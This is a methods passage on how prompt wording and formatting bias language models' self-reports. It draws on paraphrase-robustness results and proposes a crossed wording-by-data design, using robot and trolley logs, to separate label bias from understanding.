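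Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire does not track one stable state of welfare. But they note that answers within each condition were consistent with one another, even though the model answered each item without seeing the others. A model can therefore give a coherent description of itself that changes when the format does. Formatting can also affect whether a model answers. With the flower emojis, Sonnet 3.7 refused so often that the researchers had to exclude the results.

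In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how paraphrasing questions with known answers affected models' responses. They took cases from law, finance and medicine, wrote many versions of the question about each one, and had nine open models answer them. In a case about someone who wants to sue a chain of shops, the versions included "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?"

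| Type of question | Average accuracy, lowest to highest model | Cases with every version right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 52% to 61% | 0% for every model |
| Multiple choice | 48% to 60% | 1.4% to 35% |

The score of zero is less striking than it looks. These models did not do much better on the yes-or-no questions than guessing, which would get about half of them right. Each case also had about 63 yes-or-no versions on average. A model that answered 99% of versions correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all 63 right in only about 53% of cases. This strict score, which requires every version to be right, falls as an experimenter adds versions, so it can't be used to compare studies with different numbers of paraphrases.

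The multiple-choice results measure the effect of a leading label more directly. The models' accuracy was 55% to 62% when the question was neutral and rose to 70% to 90% when it named the right option. When the question named a wrong option, accuracy fell for seven of the nine models. With only questions that named the right option, the benchmark would have made the models seem much more capable than they were.

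Self-report experiments often have no correct answer to score, but researchers can still report the result for every paraphrase and identify the lowest and highest. Kim and colleagues also used a good method for writing the paraphrases. A language model drafted them, and experts in each field accepted or rejected each one. In the robot study, the alternatives to "proximity to obstacles" might include "distance to the nearest object" and "free space around you".

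The experimenter should choose the paraphrases before seeing any results, to avoid keeping only the ones that work, and should vary the whole prompt. If every version mentions a camera, for example, the answers may agree because of that shared cue. Berg and colleagues' five opening prompts had this weakness, since all of them discouraged abstract or third-person language.

### Crossing the wording with the data

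The most informative check combines two wordings with two sets of data. The model receives either technical or generic terms, and either the robot's own log or a log from something that isn't a robot. This gives four conditions. For each wording, the experimenter then calculates:

difference = share of "robot" answers with the robot's log − share of "robot" answers with the other log

The difference shows how well the answers separate the two bodies under that wording. It is zero if the model outputs "robot" equally often for both. The table gives two sets of invented results.

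| Possible result | Wording | Robot's log | Other log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mainly add bias | Technical | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| | Generic | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Labels aid understanding | Technical | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| | Generic | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

In both cases, an experimenter who tested only the robot would see 90% with technical terms and 60% with generic ones. With the other log, the experimenter could see that the same 30-point gain can have opposite meanings.

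If the labels mainly add bias, technical terms make the model answer "robot" more often for both bodies, especially the wrong one. Generic wording then lowers the score on the robot but doubles the difference between the two bodies, making the answers more informative. If the labels aid understanding, technical terms help the model both identify the robot and reject the other body. Generic wording would then remove necessary information, and a low score would understate the model's ability with properly labelled data.

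The simple difference can mislead when a share is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose technical terms gave 99% and 90%, and generic terms gave 60% and 20%. The differences would be 9 and 40 points, but d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory, would be about 1.0 and 1.1. The model would be almost equally sensitive with both wordings, and the technical terms would mostly have made it more likely to say "robot". A report should give all four shares so that readers can calculate either measure.

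Ideally, the technical terms should also be true of the other body, because otherwise the experiment would mix the effect of a label with the effect of a false statement. A person carrying the sensors in a backpack would have no wheel encoders, but a hand-pushed trolley could carry all the same sensors, including wheel encoders, without being a robot.

The two logs should also come from the same room, with similar routes and speeds and the camera at the same height. If the trolley's pictures showed a corridor and the robot's showed a laboratory, the model might tell the logs apart by their surroundings. The person pushing the trolley should stay out of the pictures too, if the aim is to test what the model can infer from movement.

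Dellibarda Varela and colleagues propose testing other robots in future work, including some with very different bodies. These tests would show whether the model's description changes with the body. But "robot" would be the right answer every time, so the tests would not show how often the model gives that answer when it is wrong.

Gemini didn't steer the robot, so researchers could run half of the crossed experiment by replaying the existing log with both wordings. The other half would need a new log from the trolley, which they could replay in the same way.

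Each complete run should count as one answer, because the steps within a run influence one another. With 100 runs in each of the four conditions, the margin of error for comparing the two differences would be about 16 points. That would be easily small enough to detect the 60-point gap in the case where labels aid understanding, but the 20-point gap in the other case would only slightly exceed it. Replaying one log shows only how the model responds to that log, so a claim about robots in general would need logs from several robots and several other bodies.

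The scoring should be simpler than in the original study. A person or judge model could sort each answer into "robot" or "not a robot" without knowing which wording or log produced it. Answers that repeat words such as "LiDAR" would reveal the wording, so a program should first replace device names with neutral terms.

### What a report should state

A report on a self-report experiment should include:

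- **The full prompt for every condition.** This covers system instructions, example answers, data field names and any earlier answers that the prompt repeats, in an appendix or a fixed version of the code.
- **Each replacement.** Readers need the original term, the new one and any information that the change removed.
- **Results with the original wording.** If the researchers didn't test it, they should explain why.
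- **Answers without data.** The share of each type of answer shows how much the prompt suggests by itself.
- **Results for every paraphrase.** The report should also state who wrote the paraphrases and whether they did so before seeing any results.
- **Results where the expected answer is false.** For the robot, these would be the answers to the trolley's log.
- **Refusals and unusable answers.** Tagliabue and Dung chose models that were willing to answer, because most of the commercial models they tried refused the questionnaire most of the time.
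- **The judge's instructions and rubric.** The report should state whether the researchers adapted the rubric to the new words, for example by giving "my distance readings" the same credit as "my LiDAR".
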